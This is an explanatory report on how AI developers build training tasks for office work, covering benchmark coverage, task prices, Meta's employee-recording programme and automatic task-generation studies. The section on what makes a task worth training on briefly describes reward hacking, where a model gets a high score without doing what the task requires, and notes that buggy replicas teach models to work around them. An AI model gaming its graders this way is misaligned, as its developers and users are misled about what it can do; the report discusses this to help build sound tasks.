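| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 | 13% |

The feasibility index ranks office and administrative work among the most trainable in the economy, yet most occupations in this group have no covered task. Mercor gives the example of law, where benchmarks cover many of the lawyers' tasks that AI could help with but hardly any such tasks for legal secretaries or court clerks.

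In an independent comparison, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford mapped 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total, to O*NET and US employment figures. They also used a language model for the mapping, but two people checked a sample of 90 and agreed with it about 90% of the time. The benchmarks were overwhelmingly about computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management, which they estimate is 88% digital, accounted for 1.4% of the examples, and legal work, which is 70% digital, accounted for 0.3%. The broadest benchmark, OpenAI's set of professional assignments called GDPval, included tasks from just under half of the 23 job families.

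The two studies disagree about why coverage is so uneven. Mercor finds that tasks from occupations with a larger total wage bill are more likely to be covered, and concludes that AI developers are starting with the largest labour markets. Wang and colleagues think benchmark builders choose tasks more because they are easy to specify and check than because they are economically valuable. Their explanation fits the full set of benchmarks better. Mercor limited the number of software benchmarks and favoured economically valuable tasks when choosing its list, which may explain some of the pattern it found.

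Wang and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by skill. Most examples involved getting information or working with computers, and very few involved interacting with other people, which is part of nearly every job. So a benchmark can appear to cover a recruiter's tasks while leaving out the conversations with candidates.

### Why trainable work can stay uncovered

One reason is cost. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) models automation as having a fixed cost for each task, such as the cost of training or fine-tuning. A developer pays this once, however many people do the work, so a task has to be common enough to recoup it. The paper estimates the size of this effect for computer vision, and it may be quite different for office work, but the same logic would explain why developers turn to lawyers' work before court clerks' work.

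Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, concentrate on data. In their model of the economy, AI's productivity at task $i$ is

$$\psi_i = f_i \cdot A_i^{\eta}, \qquad A_i = \int W(i,j)\, D_j \, dj$$

Here $D_j$ is the data accumulated from doing task $j$, and $W(i,j)$ is how useful that data is for task $i$. Adding up the data from every task, weighted by its usefulness for task $i$, gives the effective data $A_i$. The exponent $\eta$ is between 0 and 1, so extra data helps less and less. The factor $f_i$ is higher for tasks where data is easily turned into productivity, and Farboodi and colleagues suggest that these include tasks whose results are easy to check.

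They also consider a version with a "cold start", in which AI can't do a task at all until it has $(C_i/f_i)^{1/\eta}$ units of effective data, where $C_i$ is a constant for the task. If $\eta$ is 0.5, halving $f_i$ quadruples the data required. So a moderate difference in how easy two tasks are to check could mean a large difference in how much data a developer needs before it sees any return.

The job-by-job version of the proposal in effect assumes that the spillover $W(i,j)$ is close to zero unless $i$ and $j$ are nearly the same task. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, automation without spillovers may start fast but always slows down, leaving many tasks that people still do. Whether AI eventually takes over those tasks too depends on how easily tasks can substitute for each other. If chains of spillovers connect every task to every other, AI eventually takes over all of them. Even then,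 automation can advance much faster in a core of data-rich tasks for a long time while little useful data reaches the rest. Programming and office work look rather like this today, though the model assumes its central relationships and doesn't estimate them from AI training runs.

The model's most questionable assumption for this purpose is that work produces usable data simply by being done. Court clerks have done their jobs for centuries without leaving a record that a language model could train on. Farboodi and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies now have to pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to make such data separately. They think human labelling and better workplace surveillance may eventually solve this problem.

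## How are tasks collected from working people and firms, and what do they cost?

Most office work leaves no record that a model could practise on, so developers have to get people to produce one. They can pay professionals to write tasks, pay engineers to copy the software that professionals use, or record people while they work. Some developers can also learn from how customers use their products. Each method captures a different part of the job.

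### Professionals who write tasks

To turn the board memo about the northern region's bad quarter into a training task, someone has to write the vague email that asks for it, assemble the forty files, and write a rubric for grading the memo and perhaps a model answer. Developers usually hire people who have done this kind of work professionally, often through suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing. The rubric might give points for spotting that one large customer left in August and deduct them for blaming the sales team without evidence.

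Writing a rubric means putting into words a judgement that people at work rarely write down. A finance director who likes a memo, for example, just forwards it to the board. Someone who invents a task knows the answer before writing the question, and naturally supplies files that lead to it. In a real company, two files might disagree about August's sales, and the only person who knows why might be away. The reference answer also leaves out some of the work, since it includes the finished memo but not the abandoned drafts or the phone call to the regional manager.

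The people Barber and Denain interviewed at AI labs and their suppliers thought that knowledge of the field and skill at prompting mattered more for this work than expertise in machine learning. One researcher suggested that a very heavy user of an AI coding tool might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of what models can do. Knowing those limits matters because a task that the model always completes is useless for training. Managing experts and checking that they hadn't used a language model to write the tasks were apparently harder than finding them. Tasks written by a model would lack the expert judgement the developer was paying for.

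Typical trainers earn $20 to $200 an hour, according to a 60 Minutes report cited in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). In October 2026, Mercor was offering finance experts $60 to $180. Mercor says it pays out more than $2 million a day, or over $700 million a year, though this covers grading answers as well as writing tasks. The work isn't secure. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors, telling them it no longer needed most generalists and would expand its team of specialists. The economist Daron Acemoglu told 60 Minutes that few people hold these jobs compared with the number AI will replace.

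Meta tried collecting tasks from its own staff. In March 2026 it set up an applied AI engineering unit, which managers described in an internal memo as "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster" (Fortune, 2026). Meta then moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into the unit to write coding puzzles and other problems that its models couldn't yet solve. Employees called this "the draft" because the alternative was to leave the company. Six weeks later, Meta gave in and let them choose, according to a Business Insider report summarised by the news site The State of AI.

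Instead of inventing tasks, professionals could hand over work they have already done. A consultant's real memo and its supporting files have the mess that invented tasks lack, but the consultant often doesn't own them. The figures are the client's, the employer may hold the copyright, and a contract may forbid sharing either. Removing names doesn't always hide the company's identity, because a sales file for a chain of eleven garden centres in one county could still reveal it. Even if the consultant agrees to the sale, the client and the colleagues whose emails are in the folder usually get no say.

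It would be hard to tell the people who write tasks what they were agreeing to. The suppliers Barber and Denain interviewed didn't always know whether a lab was using their tasks for reinforcement learning or to generate examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the writers are unlikely to know more.

### Copies of workplace software

A folder of files may be enough of an environment for writing a memo. But a model learning to update customer records needs customer-management software, and no company would let a half-trained model make thousands of attempts on its real customers' records, so engineers build replicas of the software. Barber and Denain describe an imitation Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and an imitation Bloomberg terminal, where it looks up five-year growth rates for a list of companies.

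A good replica reproduces the controls and their consequences. If the model deletes an invoice, the invoice stays deleted and the totals change. The training software can also reset a replica so that every attempt in a group starts from the same state, which is necessary for a fair comparison in GRPO.

A copy of the software a firm uses doesn't include the firm's records or employees. A real customer database contains years of entries by people who used the "notes" field in different ways. When a model sends a message in an imitation Slack, nobody answers unless the developer has another model play the colleague.

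Poor replicas not only leave features out but also teach the model the wrong behavior. If the date filter in the imitation Airbnb doesn't work, the model will learn to get around it. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that so many environments were useless because "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they have an AI write it without much checking.

Barber and Denain cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which puts the cost of a copied website at about $20,000. One of their interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. If 200 tasks share each copy, the website adds about $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds about $1,500.

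The company that makes the software could do this better than anyone, because it knows the product's odd cases and already has the code. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and to OpenAI's shopping partnerships with Shopify, which runs online shops for retailers, and Stripe, which processes payments. They think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, but the terms aren't public. Other companies don't want AI agents using their products. Amazon has blocked most of them from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

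Developers with a popular product can also collect tasks from their users. Cursor can build training tasks from what programmers ask its coding tool to do. These requests are as vague as requests in ordinary work, and what the programmer does next gives some evidence of whether the result was good. That evidence is ambiguous, because a programmer who deletes the model's code may have found a bug or may have changed their mind about the feature. User data also covers only work that people already bring to the product, so a coding company won't learn much about payroll this way. The code may also belong to an employer who never agreed to its use in training, which is the same problem as the consultant's but on a larger scale.

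### Recording people at work

Meta went further in April 2026, when it began installing software on its American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen. It called the programme the Model Capability Initiative. According to Reuters' *Meta to capture employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the company told staff that its models struggled with things people do without thinking, like choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described the goal as a company in which AI agents "primarily do the work" and people direct and review them.

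A recording of an employee's work captures details that a written task leaves out, such as false starts, the order in which they open files, and time spent looking for a password. It is a trajectory but not yet a task, because it has no grader and often no explicit request. Meta could use a recording directly for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, someone would still have to work out what the employee was trying to do, rebuild the starting conditions and decide how to score another attempt.

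A recording also doesn't contain the employee's reasons. A developer can infer more of them by recording more, but that leaves the employee with less privacy. Meta's spokesperson said the focus was on how people use computers, not on what was on their screens. But a model trained only on the movements would learn how to open a dropdown menu without learning which item to choose. One Meta employee, who analysed the tool's log files with the help of Anthropic's Claude, thought the data would support an AI that could choose which dropdown to click, what to select and what to do next.

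She also found that the tool collected web addresses, code changes and anything employees copied and pasted, and stored them unencrypted. Other employees replicated the analysis. Meta called the conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but wouldn't answer questions about them, according to a Reuters story that Allwork.Space published as *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026). Meta did confirm that the tool covered roughly 200 apps and websites. Some employees complained that it used up a month's home internet allowance within days.

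Staff had objected from the start. They asked how Meta would keep their health and financial details out of the data, given that the tool could monitor their use of Gmail. Bosworth suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. When someone asked about opting out, he replied that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", as quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Employees understandably suspected that they were training their replacements, since Meta confirmed in the same week that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

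After more than 1,500 people signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, as The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reported in June.

American law gave them little protection. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to inform them. Meta didn't install the tool in Europe, where the law is much stricter, but it still captured some Europeans' messages. If someone in Dublin wrote to a colleague in California, the tool recorded the message on the Californian's computer. Meta told staff that it had separated the data from people's identities and so couldn't look up or delete any individual's records, though European law generally gives people a right to have such data deleted. Kleanthi Sardeli, a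 lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, objected more broadly that people wrote those messages to do their jobs, and that training an AI model on them is incompatible with that purpose.

On June 18, Meta learned that employees across the company could open the recorded data, and its first attempt at a fix failed, according to Outlook Business. The exposed data included private conversations and information about people's performance at work. Meta paused the programme over the exposure on June 22 and said it had no indication that anyone had looked at the data improperly, according to a Reuters story published by Allwork.Space as *Meta Pauses Employee Activity Tracking Program Over Data Security Concerns* (2026). Bosworth later explained that a researcher had moved sensitive data to a place where it didn't belong, and insisted that there had been no outside intrusion, according to The Next Web's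 *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*.

In September the recording was still suspended, over 1,800 people had signed the petition, and Meta was indicating that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta hasn't said whether it ever used the data to train a model. So the best-known attempt to collect office work by recording it has provided plenty of evidence about the problems a company faces when it tries this without consent, but no public evidence about whether the method works.

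### What makes a task worth training on

The lab has to decide whether to use a task, whoever wrote it. The people Barber and Denain interviewed cared most about resistance to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Making a grader resistant enough takes many rounds of testing and repair.

They also wanted tasks of the right difficulty. Their minimum pass rate of 2–3% differs slightly from a standard of one success in 64 or 128 attempts, since one success in 128 is a pass rate of only 0.8%. If a task's true pass rate is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 73% in 64 attempts and 92% in 128. A lab that tests each task with 64 attempts will therefore throw away about a quarter of the tasks with a 2% pass rate.

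If the model never succeeds, the lab can't tell from the scores whether the task is very hard or impossible, perhaps because its author forgot to include a file. One founder's answer was a *blind solve*, in which a second professional attempts the task without having seen the solution. If that person succeeds, the task is feasible and the lab can keep it for later. One interviewee wanted a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model would become able to do some of the 0% tasks as it improved on the others.

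The same person suggested dropping a task once the pass rate reached about 70%, probably because the lab has better uses for the computing time. At that rate, all 16 attempts in a group will succeed only 0.3% of the time, so the model can still learn from nearly every group. But once a model succeeds at the revenue table in seven attempts out of ten, another thousand attempts will improve it less than a thousand attempts at something it usually gets wrong.

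Tasks are a recurring expense because labs retire them once they become too easy. A lab that buys ten thousand tasks can use them to train models within a certain range of ability, but will need harder ones for the next model.

Another researcher wanted tasks to share skills. A model might first make a revenue table, then a chart from it, then a memo that relies on the chart. This is hard to organise when hundreds of contractors are each writing tasks alone. Several interviewees said the broader problem of keeping quality up while producing more was the main constraint on the whole business. One founder said it was the only thing keeping the company's revenue from growing faster.

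### Prices, and the argument that they should rise

Multiple interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000. Some especially complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000, but such prices are rare. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. At $1,000 a task, a $400,000 contract would buy 400 tasks.

At $100 an hour, $2,000 pays for 20 hours of professional time, but the money has to cover the supplier's margin as well as the work of writing the request, the files and the rubric. A blind solve of an eight-hour assignment would alone cost $800. The usual prices are therefore too low for most assignments that take a person more than a day or two, unless the professionals charge less or the supplier skips the checking.

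A higher price can reflect exclusivity rather than a better task. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights, so the same task that sells for $400 without exclusivity would cost $1,600 to $2,000 with it.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize predicted in August 2025 that within about a year labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models. They reasoned from the cost of the computing. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of software repair, an attempt took about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, attempts at the hardest current training tasks already took about 100,000, and transcripts were growing fivefold a year, so they assumed 500,000. For the price of a token they used the $15 per million that xAI charged customers for output from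 its Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts at each task, one training run costs

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 64 = \$480$$

per task. If the lab uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. At the 100,000 tokens of August 2025, the five runs would cost $480, which is presumably why Erdil and colleagues thought it already inefficient to spend much less than $500 on a task. Barber and Denain quote the $2,400 as an estimate of what training uses per task, but it was a projection for a year later.

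The argument that high computing costs justify high task prices depends on the two being complements, meaning that spending too little on one wastes money spent on the other. Suppose a lab can buy a task for $100 or a better one for $1,000, and training on either takes $2,400 of computing. The totals are $2,500 and $3,400, so the better task costs 36% more and is worth buying if the model learns at least 36% more from it. This argument is good as long as computing is that expensive. If computing costs $150, the totals are $250 and $1,150, and the model would have to learn 4.6 times as much from the better task to justify buying it.

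In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1 in computing, whereas Erdil and colleagues' figures imply $7.50. He still agreed that spending on an environment could reasonably be within a factor of ten of spending on the computing to train with it. Xiaomi's published settings for *MiMo-V2.6*, with 16 attempts of roughly 130,000 tokens, allow these estimates to be checked against a real training run.

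| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Attempts | Computing per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, one run | $7.50 | 64 | $480 |
| Erdil and colleagues, five runs | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 |
| Greenblatt | $0.10–$1 | 100–1,000 | $10–$1,000 |
| Xiaomi's settings at Erdil and colleagues' token price, one run | $1.95 | 16 | $31 |

Greenblatt and Mechanize roughly agree on the number of attempts and differ mostly on the price of a token and the length of an attempt. Erdil and colleagues defend the $15 price as an opportunity cost, since a lab that trains on a chip can't also rent it to customers. That is right only if customers would buy all of the extra capacity at full price. The calculation also applies the output price to the whole transcript, although much of an agent's transcript is files and tool results that the model reads rather than writes, and providers charge less for those.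 So even the $31 in the last row is probably too high for Xiaomi, but leading American labs may well use more and longer attempts.

On the price evidence so far, Mechanize's forecast was too high. Barber and Denain's usual range stops at $2,000, and its lower end is well under the $500 that Erdil and colleagues already considered the sensible minimum. The interviews took place before the forecast period ended, and prices may have risen since. Mercor's hourly rates for October 2026 don't suggest a sharp rise, but the price of a task also depends on how many hours it takes, which the rates don't include. Greenblatt's estimate of $10 to $1,000 fits the reported prices better, though a range that wide would fit many possible prices.

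Erdil and colleagues were more accurate about the kind of labour that labs would want. They expected labs to move from large numbers of cheap contractors to experts who spend months on the work. A month later, xAI replaced generalists with specialists, and Meta drafted thousands of well-paid engineers to do the work. Their prediction that labs would rely less on software-generated tasks has been much less accurate, since developers now build coding environments automatically by the hundred thousand. Mechanize sells carefully built tasks, so it had a financial interest in both predictions.

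Total spending would have grown a great deal even if prices had not risen. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. The run that Mechanize's founders imagine, a thousand times the size of DeepSeek-R1's, would need tasks that take people about 50 million hours in all, or roughly 6 million eight-hour assignments. These would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion at the same prices. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026 is around $19 billion, so a leading lab could probably afford this many tasks, but it might not find enough people to write and check them well.

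### Whether better tasks would speed up progress

If labs have been training on bad tasks, then good ones might produce a sudden leap. Some people in the industry do think tasks are the main thing missing. SemiAnalysis quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that current algorithms could automate white-collar work even if they never improved, given enough of the right kinds of data. (The writer mentions that Douglas is a roommate.)

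Greenblatt expects better environments to matter a lot over the next year or two, but not to push progress above its existing trend. He thinks labs were already getting better environments in late 2024 and 2025, and that this explains a substantial part of their progress in that period. A steady trend in AI consists of many improvements that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them. If environments stopped improving, progress would fall below the trend.

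This doesn't contradict Douglas's claim about what current methods could eventually do, given the data, because Greenblatt is talking about how fast they might get there.

One objection is that labs only recently began to take environments seriously, so most of the benefit is still to come. Greenblatt replies that labs would have to move engineers from other research to environments, and he assumes that their other work would have been nearly as useful. This assumption is the weak point of his argument, because it requires labs to have divided their effort fairly sensibly all along. The lab researcher who described so many environments as useless gives some reason to doubt that. Greenblatt accepts that progress would speed up if labs had so far got little value from good environments and these were much better than the alternatives, but he saw no public evidence for this.

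Barber and Denain's interviews give Greenblatt some support of a different kind. The people doing the work say the constraint is managing experts and checking what they produce, and organisations tend to get better at that slowly. If the constraint were money, a lab could remove it in a quarter by signing larger contracts. Greenblatt expected a scale-up that relied on large amounts of human labour to take some time.

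His forecast about the trend is harder to check than his forecast about prices, because labs changed their algorithms, computing power and environments all at once in 2026 and don't publish how much each contributed. Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that better tasks had caused it. A lab could test this by training the same model twice with the same computing budget, once on its 2025 tasks and once on its 2026 tasks, and comparing the results on work that neither set contains.

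## Can tasks be made from existing files and software instead of written by experts?

If people who can write and check good tasks are scarce, a developer can try using software instead. A language model can invent a thousand bookkeeping assignments in an afternoon, but many of them will refer to files that don't exist or contain figures that don't add up. More careful methods start from existing material, such as a working program or a public document, and test each task before it is used for training.

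Erdil and colleagues argued in 2025 that generating tasks automatically was a poor use of a lab's budget because, although the lab gets more tasks for the same money, they are less varied and their rewards are less informative. In 2026, several groups generated thousands of tasks and trained models on them, and their results can be used to partly check this argument.

### Rebuilding existing software

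Barnett and colleagues proposed replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software from a detailed specification. They chose software because, like the text used for pre-training, it is already abundant online. They suggested starting with small command-line tools (programs that people operate by typing), such as obscure encryption utilities, and moving on to websites, professional software and games. Checking the result is unusually clear-cut because the new program's output either matches the original's or doesn't, though they expected good tests to take a lot of engineering.

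AI agents can now do much of that engineering. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started with 30,459 public code repositories and ended with 1,648 environments. For each one, an agent compiles the source code into a working program. The model in training has to write a copy of this program, using the program and its documentation but not the source code or the internet. Other agents write tests that compare the two programs' output on the same inputs. The software discards a test if the original program fails it, if repeated runs give different results, if a dummy program passes it, or if it checks too little. This leaves about 400 tests per program, which run 73% of the original's code on average, so a copy could pass them all and still get wrong what the rest of the code does.

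Yang, Bao and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, on a stronger model's attempts at these tasks. They tested it on 200 programs from *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built for this kind of work. The average share of tests passed rose from 34.9% to 42.8%, but the number of programs on which the model passed at least 95% of the tests fell from seven to three. Having separate sessions take turns writing and reviewing the code helped more than the fine-tuning did, raising the average to 55.7% for the original model and 56.3% for the fine-tuned one.

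*MindForge* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from fewer programs. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier Qwen model on about a thousand trajectories from 562 programs, and its score on the same benchmark rose from 38.0% to 49.5%. They kept any trajectory that ended with a program that compiled, whether or not the program behaved correctly. The two studies used different base models, teachers and working setups, so this result doesn't show that filtering by tests is useless. The trained model also used 5.7 times as many tokens per task as it had before training, so some of what it learned may have been to keep working longer. It also improved on seven other software benchmarks, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it on office work.

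A model may have read the code of these public programs during pre-training, so a replication task could reward it for remembering. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of 25 programs, screens for this. Models rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some that they apparently had, so memory probably isn't the main reason they succeed. In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the best versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Replication can therefore supply very long, strictly checked tasks that current models sometimes complete, which is what reinforcement learning needs.

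These tasks are still very different from most paid work, because the model can check what the result should be by running the original program. If it doesn't know how the toolkit treats an empty file, it can run the toolkit on one. It has no equivalent way to find out what a finance director wants from a memo about the northern region. Replication should teach a model to follow detailed instructions, notice its earlier mistakes and not settle for something that looks good enough. These skills would all help with the memo, but replication gives no practice in working out what the director wants.

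The same method is harder to apply to office work, where it would mean hiding a finished report and asking the model to rebuild it. The public web has plenty of finished reports but rarely the many files and the vague email request behind them, so software has to create these missing parts of the assignment. Grading is also harder, because two good memos about the same quarter can differ, and a model's memo needn't match the original to be good.

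### Inventing an office around real files

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, start from real documents and invent the rest. GLM-5.2, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, carries out every step:

1. It takes one of 65 occupations from O\*NET and searches the public web for documents that someone in that job would handle. A log of earlier sources stops it from using the same file twice.
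2. It writes companion files to complete the situation, such as a ledger, a price list or an internal memo, and reuses the names and units in the real documents.
3. It writes a request in the style of an ordinary workplace message, then a rubric with about 42 criteria.
4. A separate agent, which sees only the request, the files and its tools, does the work.
5. The model scores the deliverable and assigns a cause to every criterion that didn't get full marks. It blames the agent if the requirement was fair, the rubric if the criterion conflicts with the files or asks too much, and the task if the request and the files contradict each other. It can blame more than one.
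6. It repairs the faults in the rubric and the task, and sends the result back to step 4. It never edits the real documents, and it leaves the agent's failures alone.

The loop ends when the model no longer attributes any lost point to a flaw in the rubric or the task. If the same criterion is still at fault after three rounds, the software discards the task and starts again.

Deciding whether lost points are due to a fault in the task serves the same purpose as having a second professional solve it blind, which is to tell a hard task from an impossible one. A lab would gradually remove everything difficult if it blamed the task for every lost point, and would train on impossible tasks if it never did.

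One of the finished tasks is an email from a manufacturing manager to an engineer called Priya. A machine that bends steel strip has an exposed chain and a gap that can catch a hand, and Priya has to compare three guard designs in an Excel workbook with exactly five sheets. A formula in the files gives the minimum distance between a hinged guard and the danger point, in inches, as 63 times the stopping time in seconds, plus 2. The slowest stop in the test data took 0.42 seconds, and the site adds an allowance of 0.10 seconds, so the guard has to be 63 × 0.52 + 2 ≈ 34.8 inches away, but only 14.5 inches are available. The rubric gives four points for the calculation and four more for explaining why this design can't go ahead as it stands. It deducts five for presenting the workbook as a final ruling on whether the machine complies with safety law.

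The assignment is detailed and quite plausible, but little of it is real. Three of the 12 files are publicly available safety booklets from the US workplace regulator, which the request describes as background. The other nine, which contain the drawings, measurements, budgets and test results, appear to be invented. The real documents keep the task on a subject that engineers deal with, but they don't supply the numbers the decision depends on.

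At first, the model attributed problems with an average of 1.66 criteria per task to the rubric and 0.92 to the task itself, or about 6% of all criteria. After three rounds, both figures were zero. The zeros are weak evidence of quality, because the software accepts a task only when the count reaches zero. Zhu and colleagues also didn't train a model on the unrepaired tasks for comparison, so their study doesn't show how much the repairs helped.

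### Planning backward from the deliverable

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does make that comparison, and it builds tasks in the opposite direction. Its software starts with an idea for an assignment, taken from a list of occupations, a public directory of skills or a real deliverable found online. A planner then works out what the finished product must contain, which calculations and judgements lead to it, and which facts those depend on. It decides where each fact will appear, such as in the request or an attached file, and marks everything the solver is supposed to derive so that the files don't include it. An agent then finds real files that fit the plan or writes new ones.

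In the worked example, a company has to choose between four suppliers of shipping cartons for the next three years. The solver must produce a workbook that compares costs and recommends a supplier. It needs each supplier's total cost in today's money, along with its quality, delivery time and capacity. The cost depends on prices, setup fees, freight charges and the number of cartons, so the planner puts the quotations and a demand forecast in a PDF. The forecast is 48,000, 60,000 and 78,000 cartons for the three years, of which 60% are standard and 40% insulated. The planner puts the timing rules in the request: the company pays setup fees at the start and discounts later costs at 8% a year.

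The solver has to put these together. If $S$ is a supplier's setup fee, $N_t$ the number of cartons in year $t$, $p_s$ and $p_i$ the prices of standard and insulated cartons, and $f$ the freight charge per carton, the cost in today's money is

$$S + \sum_{t=1}^{3} \frac{N_t\,(0.6\,p_s + 0.4\,p_i + f)}{1.08^{t}}$$

The plan is sound, but the quotation that the agent produces for Supplier C doesn't state whether the price includes freight, so $f$ is unknown for that supplier. To find gaps like this, the software has a model attempt the task without seeing the plan and report any problem in the materials that prevents it from finishing. Another model, the refiner, then adds a freight charge of $0.15 per carton to the quotation. That comes to $7,200, $9,000 and $11,700 in the three years respectively, or about $23,700 in total in today's money. Assuming that freight was included would have understated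 Supplier C's cost by that much, which might have changed the recommendation.

The easiest way to repair a broken task is to remove the difficult part. The refiner could have pasted in a finished cost table, or dropped the comparison and asked for a summary of the quotations. After every repair, a separate review compares the task with the original idea and plan, and rejects it if essential work is missing. Adding the freight charge passes this review because the solver still has to do all the calculations. The solver then attempts the task again to check that the repair worked. In a sample of 5,000 tasks, about 70% needed no repair, and only 24 still had a blocking fault after three rounds, the maximum allowed.

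Not every fault triggers a repair, though. If a figure is wrong but the solver can still produce the workbook, the task goes into the training data unless it also has a blocking fault.

Zeng and colleagues produced 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations this way, using about 11.7 million tokens for each task they attempted. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each attempt would cost about $12, compared with the $200 to $2,000 per task that labs usually pay suppliers. At that price, the fixed cost of adding an occupation is no longer a major obstacle. The 65 occupations in *WorkGenesis* already include court clerks and data entry keyers, which benchmark builders have mostly passed over. But in both systems a task consists of reading files and producing one, so neither would cover a bookkeeper's phone calls to customers who haven't paid.

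### How much the models gained

Both groups trained the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments. They report Elo ratings, as used in chess. A judge model compares two models' deliverables for the same assignment, and a model's rating rises as it wins more often. By the usual formula, a model rated 100 points higher wins about 64% of the comparisons, and one rated 300 points higher wins about 85%.

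| | WorkGenesis | WorkFactory |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 20,000 | 112,686 |
| Occupations | 65 | 612 |
| Model whose work the student imitated | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
| Student's rating before training | 1053 | 879 |
| Student's rating after training | 1352 | 1565 |
| Teacher's rating | 1510 | 1646 |
| Share of the gap to the teacher closed | 65% | 89% |

The two groups used different versions of the rating scale, so the same untrained model starts at 1053 in one column and 879 in the other, and the final ratings can't be compared directly. Other settings differed too. On JobBench, which covers work that people would most like to hand over, the untrained model scored 15.0 in one study and 28.9 in the other. Training raised these scores to 25.2 for Fx-Work-35B and 62.4 for WorkPilot-35B-A3B. Fx-Work-35B also nearly doubled its pass rate on APEX-Agents, a set of long tasks from banking,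 consulting and law, from 13.4% to 25.2%.

These are large gains, but neither group used reinforcement learning, and nor did the two studies of replication. All four fine-tuned a student model to imitate trajectories collected from a stronger one. The results therefore show that automatically built tasks are good for collecting demonstrations from a strong model, but not that a model could improve on these tasks by trial and error. A lab would need that to make its best model better, because there is no stronger model for it to imitate.

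The choice of teacher made a large difference. Zeng and colleagues collected a second set of trajectories on 30,000 of their tasks from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model than GLM-5.3. The student that imitated GLM-5.3 reached 1483, and the one that imitated DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 1248. This 235-point gap is close to the 219-point gap between the teachers themselves. The choice of teacher could also explain much of the difference between the two columns in the table, since GLM-5.3 is rated 288 points above GLM-5.2 on the newer scale.

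Better construction had a smaller effect. Zeng and colleagues built three sets of 5,000 tasks. The first set used a plan that listed only the files, the second used the backward plan for each piece of information, and the third used the backward plan and repairs. A model then reported the faults in each set.

| Share of tasks with this fault | Files planned only | Information planned | Planned and repaired |
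|---|---|---|---|
| Files contradict each other | 32.8% | 25.7% | 4.8% |
| Result can't be derived from the materials | 24.9% | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Necessary evidence is missing | 9.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Materials give away the answer | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| A stated fact is false | 4.5% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| **Student's rating after training** | **1245** | **1293** | **1326** |

Planning added 48 points and repair another 33, for a total of 81. A model with an 81-point advantage wins about 61% of comparisons. The study's other ratings for this model have margins of error of roughly 25 points either way, so part of the gain from repair could be noise. Planning spelled out every derivation, and the materials then revealed the answer more often, perhaps because the agent writing the files copied derived results into them. Repair more than reversed this increase.

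The worst set did surprisingly well. Files contradicted each other in a third of its tasks, and a quarter required a result that nobody could derive, yet training on it raised the model's score from 879 to 1245, which is 82% of the gain from the best set. A student trained with the weaker teacher reached about the same score, 1248, using six times as many tasks, all of them planned and repaired.

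Bad tasks probably do little harm when a model learns by imitation. If a quotation leaves out the freight charge, a good teacher might state an assumption and carry on, which is worth imitating. Bad tasks may do more harm in reinforcement learning, depending on the fault. If no attempt can meet a rubric criterion, every attempt loses the same points, and GRPO cancels the deduction when it subtracts the group's average. But if a criterion contains a wrong answer, attempts that make the same mistake score above average, and training reinforces the mistake. The 81 points may therefore understate the value of repairing tasks for reinforcement learning, though these experiments don't show whether they do.

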